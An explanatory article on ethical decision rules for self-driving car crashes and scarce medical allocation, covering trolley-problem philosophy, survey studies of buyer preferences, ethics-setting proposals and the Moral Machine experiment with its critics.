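# AI decision rules for crash and resource-allocation dilemmas

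## The dilemmas, the candidate principles and who might choose between them

A decision rule is any procedure that picks one option from those available. In crash and resource-allocation dilemmas, automated systems use such rules to decide who bears an unavoidable harm or who receives a scarce resource. An engineer may write the rule by hand, a committee may set it as weights in a formula, or a computer may learn it from data.

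In a crash dilemma, every manoeuvre open to a vehicle harms someone. An allocation dilemma is a choice of who receives a scarce good, such as a kidney. Philosophers argued about both long before anyone had to program an autonomous vehicle (AV), which drives itself without human supervision, and much of their vocabulary comes from an essay on abortion.

### The trolley problem

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and a single workman is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought the driver should clearly steer towards the single workman. She compared this case with that of a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice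 one life to save five, yet most people find it appalling. Foot drew the same contrast between two medical cases. A doctor with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it. But the doctor may not kill somebody to make a serum from the body, even if the serum would save several lives.

One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which people may sometimes cause a death as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. Foot came to prefer the explanation that people have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to aid them, and that the negative duty is generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so on this view he should do the least injury he can. The doctor with the drug has to choose between duties to aid different people. The judge would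 have to injure someone to aid others, so the number of people saved does not by itself determine what he should do.

On this account, both dilemmas defined above are of the easier kind, at least if a car's software is treated as its driver. In a crash, the choice is between injuring some people and injuring others, and with an organ waiting list it is between aiding some and aiding others. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, goes further and argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that she never conceived it as one.

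Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the difficulty its name and its best-known form. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she described a bystander who sees that the driver has fainted and who can throw a switch to send the trolley from five people towards one. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five die but kills nobody. So if killing one is worse than letting five die, as Thomson read Foot, he must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it, which raises the question of why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others who need organs.

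A natural answer is that the surgeon uses the patient as a means, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the one man vanished. Thomson tested this answer with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man to be there, but Thomson could not believe that the extra track made a major moral difference. She later decided she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this later view is also mistaken, so the puzzle is still open.

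### What a car changes

Unlike the tram driver, who faces one emergency, an AV's makers choose a policy, because they settle the car's behaviour long before any crash and the same software runs in every car of the fleet. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a similar case in 1996. In Kamm's example, the programmers of a self-driving ambulance must decide beforehand whether it will always put speed to the hospital first, even where that means running into pedestrians, or never do so.

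The driver also knows exactly what will happen on each track, whereas programmers do not. This is one of the main reasons Nyholm and Smids doubted the analogy in their 2016 paper, *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. Software has to work with risk, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. Suppose that staying in lane exposes five people to a 10% chance of death each, while swerving exposes one cyclist to a 40% chance. The expected deaths are 0.5 for staying and 0.4 for swerving, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would make the car swerve. A rule that minimises the highest individual risk would keep it in lane. If staying were certain to kill all five people and swerving were certain to kill the cyclist, the highest individual risk would be 100% either way, and the second rule would not favour either option.

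Responsibility is also harder to set aside. Nyholm observes that when students ask whether the person at the switch would go to prison, philosophy teachers usually tell them to ignore the question. Companies cannot ignore questions of blame, which arose at once after an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Some philosophers still defend the comparison with trolley cases. Geoff Keeling treats trolley-like crashes as idealisations, similar to the ideal gas law, that help in working out which values matter most. That seems right, though an idealised case cannot supply the probabilities that the software needs.

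Because a rule governs many cars, one owner's choice also affects everyone else. This can produce a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Suppose a self-protective setting removes one unit of risk from a car's owner but adds two units to other people. Each owner gains by switching it on, whatever the others do, but if all of them do, each avoids one unit of risk and takes on two, on average. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, reports preferences that could lead to this dilemma. The people surveyed wanted others to buy cars that would sacrifice a passenger for the greater good but preferred to ride in cars that would not.

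### The candidate principles

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) set out a standard list of principles for medicine in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. They sorted eight simple principles into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefit, and promoting and rewarding social usefulness. They judged that no single principle was sufficient and that a workable system has to combine several. In the debate about cars, people use some of these principles and also consider who created the danger and who does the harm.

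The simplest principle is the utilitarian one, which picks the option with the least total harm or the greatest total benefit. Someone still has to decide whether to count deaths, injuries or years of life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, gave the classic defence, that more people count for more because each person counts equally. He was replying to *Should the Numbers Count?*, in which Taurek (1977) denied that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked for whom they would be worse, since none of the five loses more than the one person would and nobody suffers the combined loss.

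Taurek proposed flipping a coin in Foot's drug case, which gives each of the six people an equal chance of survival. He would have done the same with fifty people on one side. But he made an exception that is relevant to rules written in advance. Suppose people jointly own a rescue ship and none of them knows where they will be when disaster strikes. They could all agree to save the larger group, because that policy gives each of them the best chance. In the drug case, someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a five-in-six chance of survival under such a policy and a one-in-two chance under the coin flip. The argument fails when people already know where they will be. If most islanders live in the north and a few in the south, a rule that the ship sails to the larger group does not serve the southerners equally. Road users are often in the southerners' position. Someone who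 never rides in an AV knows in advance which side they will be on under a rule for choosing between passengers and pedestrians.

Lotteries are rare outside philosophy. *Lottery or Triage?* gives as an unusual example Oregon's use of one to allocate places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. It also cites a widely read 2020 article on the COVID-19 pandemic that recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses, where the lottery only breaks ties.

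Priority to the worst-off can take the form of a maximin rule, which picks the option in which the worst-off person fares best. A rougher version, "sickest first", is known in hospitals. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports that Persad and his co-authors rejected it because it ignores how well a patient is likely to do and favours those who are sickest today over others who might be worse off later.

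Priority to the young rests on the idea of "fair innings", that everyone should be entitled to an average life span, so someone who has lived fewer years has the stronger claim. *Systemising triage* reports that COVID-19 triage guidelines disagreed on this principle. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society put younger patients first where clinical priority was similar, while Spain's health ministry rejected the criterion as a violation of equal human dignity. Defenders of age priority reply that age differs from other fixed traits because everyone who is old now was once young and benefited from the same priority. This reply is less convincing for people who were already old when the rule was introduced.

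Responsibility matters more on roads than on hospital wards. Kamm and Antti Kauppinen point out that the people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, whereas a real crash may begin with one person's recklessness, and it can seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk. The philosopher John Harris objects to letting machines "punish" people in this way. It would also be difficult in practice for the software to judge fault in the moments before an impact.

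The last principle distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, and gives more weight to an injury the system inflicts than to one it fails to prevent. Thomson held that a trolley driver who does nothing kills the five by driving into them, while a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. The principle is awkward to apply to a car that holds its course, because the car may look like the bystander but is also driving into people. In organ allocation, the distinction rarely helps to choose between patients, because whoever misses out has gone without aid.

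### One organ, two patients

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* notes that favouring the worst-off and maximising total benefit often conflict in transplantation. In a hypothetical example of this conflict, two patients need the only available organ. It would raise patient A's chance of surviving the year from 20% to 50%, and patient B's from 50% to 95%.

| Who receives the organ | A's chance of survival | B's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
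|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 20% | 95% | 1.15 |
| Decided by a fair coin | 35% | 72.5% | 1.075 |

Under priority to the worst-off, A receives the organ because A is in more danger without it. The maximin rule gives the same result, because the lower of the two survival chances is 50% if A receives the organ and 20% if B does. Under a utilitarian rule that counts survivors, B receives it, because the organ would raise B's chance of survival by 45 percentage points and A's by 30. Over a hundred such pairs, always choosing B would leave about 15 more people alive after a year than always choosing A.

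A lottery gives each patient a 50% chance of getting the organ, but before the draw, B is still about twice as likely as A to survive. Giving them equal chances of survival in this case requires giving the organ to A outright. Applying the other principles requires facts that the example leaves out, such as the patients' ages or whether either is responsible for their illness.

### Three ways to build a principle into software

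The most direct method is a written constraint, an instruction that excludes some options or puts one consideration ahead of all others. For example, a constraint might give priority to any patient with less than a 25% chance of surviving the year without a transplant. Patient A, whose chance is 20%, then receives the organ regardless of how much B would gain. Constraints are easy to read and check, but a small change in an estimate can change a patient's priority. A would lose this priority if the estimate rose to 26%. A constraint can also exclude every option, as "Never harm anyone" does in a crash dilemma, so the programmer needs a further rule for these cases.

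A weighted formula trades considerations off against each other. Let urgency be a patient's chance of dying within the year without the organ, which is 80 for A and 50 for B, and let benefit be the gain in percentage points, 30 for A and 45 for B. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1,

score = *w* × urgency + (1 − *w*) × benefit.

A scores 30 + 50*w* and B scores 45 + 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is one third. A receives the organ if *w* is higher, and B does if it is lower. The whole moral disagreement between the two principles therefore becomes a disagreement about the value of *w*, which no medical fact can settle.

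The remaining method is to learn the rule from choices. Researchers put pairwise comparisons to people, meaning questions that ask them to choose between two described options, and then fit a model that predicts the answers. In a common version the model gives each option a score like the one above and turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(a person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

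The computer adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60% of respondents gave the organ to A, the difference in scores would have to be about 0.4. Researchers cannot tell from that one pair whether respondents cared a great deal about urgency or very little about benefit, so they need many pairs with different figures. Nyholm notes that Sütfeld and colleagues did something similar in 2017 for crashes that people experienced in virtual reality, with predictors such as whether a person or an animal stood in the way. The computer sets *w*, but someone still has to choose the respondents and the features that the questions mention.

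In practice designers can mix these methods, for instance by applying constraints first, scoring whatever options remain and drawing lots between equal scores.

### Who might choose the rule

Someone has to pick the principle and set the numbers. For cars, Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, begins with whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings" at all. The candidates are these:

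- The owner could choose a setting when buying the car, as in the half-joking proposal in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* to build a "Toyota Altruist" and a "Toyota Egoist" and let customers decide.
- The manufacturer could fix one rule for every car it sells, and in 2016 a Mercedes representative told an interviewer that the company's cars would always put their owners first.
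- The general public could supply the rule through surveys such as the Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare.
- The people affected, such as patients on a waiting list or the residents of a town, could agree on a policy before any of them knows who will need it.
- Experts in ethics, medicine or engineering could draft the rule and publish their reasons.
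- Legislators could set a single rule by statute, after the slow legal and moral deliberation that Harris wants for decisions about life and death.

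## Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

The social dilemma described above is based on preferences reported in six online surveys, which Bonnefon and colleagues ran between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants were US residents who each earned 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so they may not represent the US public.

### Approving and buying

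In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85 for how cars should behave and 70 for how respondents expected them to behave. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved, to about the level in the first survey.

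A gap between approving of the car and wanting to buy it appeared in the third survey, in which some of the 259 participants imagined having a relative in the car with them. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 out of 100 if it minimised casualties, against 50 if it protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* points out that the protective car was more attractive to people who imagined a relative aboard.

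In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash rules, once for how moral each rule was, once for how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they were to buy a car that followed it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for buying. A car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three, so people were not objecting simply to killing one person to save ten.

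The last two surveys were about the law. The 376 people in the fifth gave self-sacrifice a median morality rating of 70, whether a human driver or software made the decision. But their average support for legally enforcing it was below the midpoint in every scenario. Support was higher for enforcing it on software than on human drivers. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 21 for buying an AV if the government required it to minimise casualties, and 59 if there was no such regulation. These two figures are ratings on a scale, not percentages of people who would buy the car.

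### A dilemma between two owners

The table below applies the earlier example to two car owners, A and B. In that example, a protective setting reduces the owner's risk by one unit and increases the risk to others by two. The numbers are illustrative, and lower is better.

| | B's car minimises harm | B's car protects B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car minimises harm** | A bears 4, B bears 4 | A bears 6, B bears 3 |
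| **A's car protects A** | A bears 3, B bears 6 | A bears 5, B bears 5 |

The protective setting always lowers its owner's risk by one unit, but if both owners choose it, each bears 5 units instead of 4. *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says* (Griffin, 2016) reports that Bonnefon compared the temptation to that of not paying taxes, since it is great if everyone pays, but not bad if everyone pays except oneself.

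Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on the surveys, objected that some of the scenarios asked respondents to imagine themselves only as passengers. Car buyers are also pedestrians at times, and the commentary suggested that people who pictured both roles might no longer prefer to buy the protective car. Picturing both roles could well increase support for a mandate, but it would not remove the dilemma, because the setting on a person's own car does not protect them from other people's cars when they are on foot.

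### Could a mandate cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues inferred that a law requiring harm-minimising cars might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of a safer technology. The arithmetic supports this if adoption does fall. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving, and that AVs cut deaths by 90%, the highest estimate the researchers cite for the reduction in accidents. Suppose also, for illustration, that AVs do half the driving and that a harm-minimising rule would prevent a tenth of the deaths they still cause.

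Without the mandate, human drivers cause 500 deaths and AVs cause 50. If the mandate deters no buyers, it saves five lives. But if the AVs' share of driving falls from 50% to 45%, total deaths rise from 550 to about 590. The break-even share is about 49.5%. Even a rule that prevented every AV death would increase total deaths if the share fell below 45%.

It is much less certain that adoption would fall. The ratings of 21 and 59 came from people who had just read about a car sacrificing its passengers, in scenarios where it was certain who would die. On the figures above, someone who kept driving themselves to avoid being sacrificed would accept a large risk to escape a much smaller one. People might do so anyway, but the researchers warned that they had measured opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and that it might change.

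### Later surveys

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) found a smaller gap between what people approve of and what they would buy when they surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose that setting for their own car. Most Japanese participants wanted cars to save pedestrians, both as a rule for everyone (55%) and in a car they might buy (57%).

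The answers changed a good deal when the question involved relatives. If a young family member would often be a passenger, 57% of the UK participants preferred a car that saved its occupants. If the family member would often be a pedestrian, 50% preferred one that saved pedestrians. The buyer's car is only one of many that a child on foot will meet, so the preference for saving pedestrians probably reflects concern more than a calculation of risk.

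Chinese participants were closer to the Americans of 2015 in what they would buy. Liu and Liu (2021) found that people were more inclined to use passenger-protecting AVs than utilitarian ones and were generally willing to pay extra for them, according to Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. Unlike the Americans, the 580 people surveyed had no moral preference for saving the most lives over saving the occupants.

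Results also differ when researchers replace certain death with risk. In a representative German survey, Sebastian Krügel showed people interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked how the AV should drive. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests the social dilemma may be milder in ordinary traffic than in the 2015 scenarios.

*Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,032 Korean respondents chose between AVs that differed in their crash rule, their safety and who was liable for accidents. People were more willing to accept an AV if it was less likely to have an accident or if the manufacturer was liable, and measurable safety mattered more to them than the crash rule. The 2015 surveys may therefore have overstated how much the rule would matter to a buyer, because they focused on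 it. But the newer studies also measure stated preferences rather than actual purchases.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) asked versions of the language model GPT-4o similar questions in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. The version trained to be self-interested became less willing to buy a utilitarian car when family members were at risk, but this is not evidence about human buyers.

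### The case for letting owners choose

Takaguchi and colleagues argue that offering buyers a choice of settings would put the most AVs on the road. Before reading about the individual settings, 74% of their UK participants said they were likely to buy an AV. Only 47% were likely to buy one if every car had to save its occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. Yet about 77% of the UK participants were likely to buy at least one of the three models offered, so a choice might keep nearly all the potential buyers. The comparison may overstate how much mandates deter buyers, because some of the fall may come from having read about who would die under each rule.

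*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial that lets passengers choose whom the car protects in a crash. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in impartial mode it minimises deaths, and in egoistic mode it always saves its passengers. Passengers could change the setting from trip to trip, for example when a child is aboard. If a crash endangers only people outside the car, the dial has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

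A finer version of the dial lets the passenger set a weight for each life. Suppose the passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, while staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted harm of staying would drop to 0.28 and the car would stay on course, whereas an impartial car would still swerve.

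Their main argument for the dial is legal. A driver who kills someone to escape a danger they did not create can often plead necessity. Whether a programmer could use this defence is controversial, since the programmer's own life is not in danger. With the dial, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice. That person might escape criminal punishment but could still have to pay damages. Insurers would presumably charge more for egoistic settings.

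Contissa and colleagues had doubts about how much choice the dial should give owners. A passenger who valued their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's could have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% chance of dying. They questioned whether necessity could excuse that, and thought regulators or courts would have to limit how selfish the setting could be. A manufacturer whose dial allowed an illegal setting would be liable too. Such a limit would be a partial mandate, since owners could choose only within it.

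### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting owners choose their cars' ethics settings leads to the bottom right-hand cell of the payoff table. Even people willing to sacrifice themselves for a larger group would notice that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch to selfish settings themselves. Their solution, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, is a government standard that requires manufacturers to follow one maxim: minimise the harm for all people affected.

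Gogoll and Müller illustrate the benefit with a crash between two cars, one carrying two people and the other carrying one. The crash will kill everyone in one car and no one in the other. If both cars protect their own occupants, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose occupants die, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Under a harm-minimising standard it is 1, because the person riding alone always dies. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people has a one-in-two chance of dying when cars protect their own occupants and a one-in-three chance under the standard.

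This is the same reasoning as in Taurek's rescue ship, and it has the same limit. A commuter who always drives alone knows which seat they will be in, and the standard raises their chance of death in such a crash from one in two to certainty. They might still accept the standard for the times when they are on foot or sharing a car, but it is no longer obvious that everyone gains.

Bracanović rejects both positions. He argues that a passenger with a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to survival, and that nobody can presume pedestrians have agreed to this. A mandate has the state sacrifice people in the same way, and also takes a grave moral decision away from individuals. He does not think a majority vote would make a mandate right. He proposes instead a car with no rule for choosing between lives.

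A car probably cannot be neutral in this way. Krügel argues that AVs distribute risk among road users even in regular traffic, whether or not anyone intends it, and that simple heuristics such as hitting the brakes do not avoid the question of how to distribute it. Always braking in lane is also a decision rule, and some people will fare worse under it than under another. Leaving out an explicit ranking of lives may still be wise, but somebody should then check who bears the resulting risk.

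*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends a compromise between personal and mandatory settings, built around defaults prescribed by law. Takaguchi and colleagues instead suggest starting with owner choice and imposing a single setting only once AVs have replaced most other cars. By then a mandate could no longer lead many people to go back to driving themselves, which resolves much of the concern about delayed adoption.

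### What Mercedes-Benz said

If neither owners nor governments choose, manufacturers have to, and in October 2016 Mercedes-Benz seemed to have done so. Christoph von Hugo, who managed its driver assistance and safety systems, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. According to *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016), he reasoned that crashes are chaotic, and that after the car is sacrificed, nobody knows what will happen to the people it was meant to save.

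That argument rests more on uncertainty than on loyalty to customers, and it doesn't always favor protecting the passenger. Even if the car could certainly save its passenger, sacrificing the passenger for ten pedestrians would save more lives on average if it had more than a 10% chance of saving all ten.

The company soon disowned the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, the parent company, saying that a quotation had been incorrect and that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another. Its engineers were focusing on keeping cars out of such situations. When Jalopnik asked Car and Driver about the alleged misquotation, the magazine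 had not yet heard of any problem.

*All things equal*, a 2025 study of AV experts' opinions, still describes Mercedes-Benz as having announced that its cars would put occupants first, despite the correction. The correction makes the remark poor evidence of how any Mercedes behaves, but the episode does show the commercial difficulty. As Jalopnik observed, a luxury brand looks monstrous if it promises to spare its customers at pedestrians' expense, and may struggle to sell cars if it promises the reverse.

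### When passengers hire the car

People can now ride in an AV without buying one, by hailing a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries people for a fare. The operator, not the passenger, chooses its software, and the operator is responsible for people outside the car as well as those inside. In the payoff table, a company that ran both cars would face a total of 8 units of risk if both minimised harm and 10 if both protected their passengers. It would have no reason to choose the protective setting as long as it bore the cost of all the injuries equally.

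Competition could bring the dilemma back if passengers chose between companies based on their crash rules, or if injuring a customer cost a company much more than injuring a stranger. Two rival companies would then be in the same position as the two owners. So far there is little sign that passengers choose this way. The participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) took their first rides because of low fares, recommendations and curiosity. They disagreed sharply about safety, and their ethical concerns included who is accountable and the lack of human-like social norms. But the study covered people who had already chosen to ride, so it can't show how many others stay away because they fear what the car might do to them.

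## The Moral Machine survey and the dispute over what it measured

The 2015 surveys mostly varied how many people a crash would kill and whether the respondent or a relative was aboard. Road users also differ in age, gender and whether they obey the signals, and covering every combination in a survey takes an enormous number of answers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan therefore joined colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere to build the Moral Machine website as a game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that players in 233 countries and territories made between June 2016 and December 2017.

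### Thirteen crashes a session

Each screen showed an AV whose brakes had failed and what would happen if it stayed on course or swerved. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. The player clicked on the outcome they preferred. The characters appeared as pictures, with an optional written description.

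Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. In every dilemma the site randomised three more attributes: which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether either group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. There were about 26 million possible combinations, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

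After the session, the site showed players which character they had spared most and which least, compared their priorities with everyone else's, and offered to share the results on social media. This helped attract about 2.3 million players, but it also meant that the players were self-selected.

### How choices become numbers

The researchers summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. In an example with invented numbers, 400 players each choose between a group of children and an equally large group of elderly people, with one group on foot and the other in the car. The table gives the number of players out of 100 who spare the children in each of four situations.

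| | Children on foot | Children in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Staying on course spares the children** | 80 | 74 |
| **Swerving spares the children** | 76 | 68 |

The children survive in 298 of the 400 choices, or 74.5%, and the elderly people survive in the other 25.5%. The AMCE for age is the difference, 0.49, the same figure Awad and colleagues found worldwide.

The same answers give the AMCEs of the other two attributes. Players keep the car on course 210 times and swerve 190 times, a difference of 0.05 in favour of inaction. They spare the group on foot 214 times and the group in the car 186 times, a difference of 0.07 in favour of pedestrians. The Moral Machine measured nine preferences at once in this way.

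Different patterns of preference can produce the same AMCE, so it does not measure the percentage of people who hold a preference. A value of 0.49 would result if every player spared the young about three times in four, or if 49% of players always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age and so spared them half the time by chance. The value also depends on the mix of scenarios. If every crash had been of the kind in the top left cell, the AMCE for age would have been 0.60. Real crashes may not come in the same mix as those on the site.

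### What the players chose

Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They moderately preferred sparing pedestrians who crossed legally over those who did not. They also favoured people of higher status, fit people and women, though less strongly than they favoured the young. The two weakest preferences were for staying on course over swerving and for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

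When characters appeared alone, a girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than an adult man or woman. The four characters that players spared most often were a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and players spared criminals less often than dogs.

The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers is not evidence against the social dilemma, because the site did not tell players that they or their relatives were in the car and did not ask which car they would buy.

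Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences, and none reversed any of them. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments should simply adopt these preferences. They pointed out that Germany's 2017 ethical guidelines prohibit distinctions by age, and warned that a government taking this position would have to explain it if an AV sacrificed children. Other researchers have built a voting system on the data, though whether a majority's preference should have any authority is a separate question. Researchers have also put similar dilemmas to language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how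 far the models' AMCEs are from the human ones.

### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the researchers used the 130 with at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine AMCEs, standardised to a common scale. An algorithm then grouped the countries with the most similar profiles, and three large clusters emerged. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Far Eastern countries such as Japan and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and several territories with French influence.

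The three clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. The preferences for young people and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had an unusually strong preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, to about the same degree.

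*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries from the project's public map. The map rescales each preference across 117 countries, so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1.

| Preference for sparing | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
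| The young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that, among the 117 countries, its players had the weakest preference for saving more lives, not that they were indifferent to how many people were saved.

Several of these differences are correlated with features of the countries. Players from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group, and those from collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, players were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally. The preference for people of higher status was stronger where incomes were more unequal, and the preference for women was stronger where women had better prospects of health and survival. Countries culturally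 closer to the United States tended to have moral preferences more similar to it, with a correlation of 0.49.

The researchers took these patterns as a sign that the data were reliable, since random clicking would not produce them. They did not claim to know the causes. Some of the differences may reflect who had internet access, because players in countries where few people are online are probably less typical of their countries than American players are of the United States.

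### Who the players were

Most players had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the US answers so that gender, age, income and education matched Census Bureau figures. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians.

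This is reassuring about those four characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for anything else that leads people to play a game about fatal crashes. The researchers themselves said policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They added that the sample arguably resembled the people most likely to use AVs early. That defence is weaker for a rule that also affects pedestrians who never ride in an AV.

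### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the survey's question, not its sample. A player who must choose between killing a man and killing a woman cannot answer that the car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray distinguished personal features, such as age, gender and status, from structural features, such as how many people are at risk and whether the car must swerve. They suspected that people wanted cars to consider only the structural features.

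Their first study had 2,352 participants from the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Each question was about a general policy on a single feature. About half the participants had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others had a third option for each feature, such as to "treat the lives of men and women equally".

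The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so the new sample and simpler questions had made little difference. Adding equal treatment as a third option changed the answers. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when equal treatment was offered, 97.9% chose it. For age, 77.3% chose equal treatment. It was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

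"Treat equally" might have been popular only because it did not mention killing. A second study, of 843 Americans, therefore worded the third option as the car deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people crossing legally.

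In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two AVs should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions on structural features alone, and the other also considered personal features. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first. But the second AV considered age, gender and status together, so anyone who wanted cars to spare children, but not to favour executives over homeless people, had to reject it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people think about age alone.

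Bigman and Gray also argued that if the Moral Machine had made players choose between Black and white people, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. They called for the same caution in interpreting the results on gender, age and class.

### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism. They agreed that the method of measurement can affect the results and that their players could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. But they thought Bigman and Gray's method also had problems.

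Their main objection was to the wording. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third had only positive connotations. The third could have been worded just as accurately as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray's second study used wording between these two extremes, and even that reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

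They also argued that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since every scenario included other differences to decide by. If millions had done so, they said, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. The arithmetic above weakens this argument, because it shows that an AMCE of 0.49 is compatible with just over half the players (more than a million people) ignoring age.

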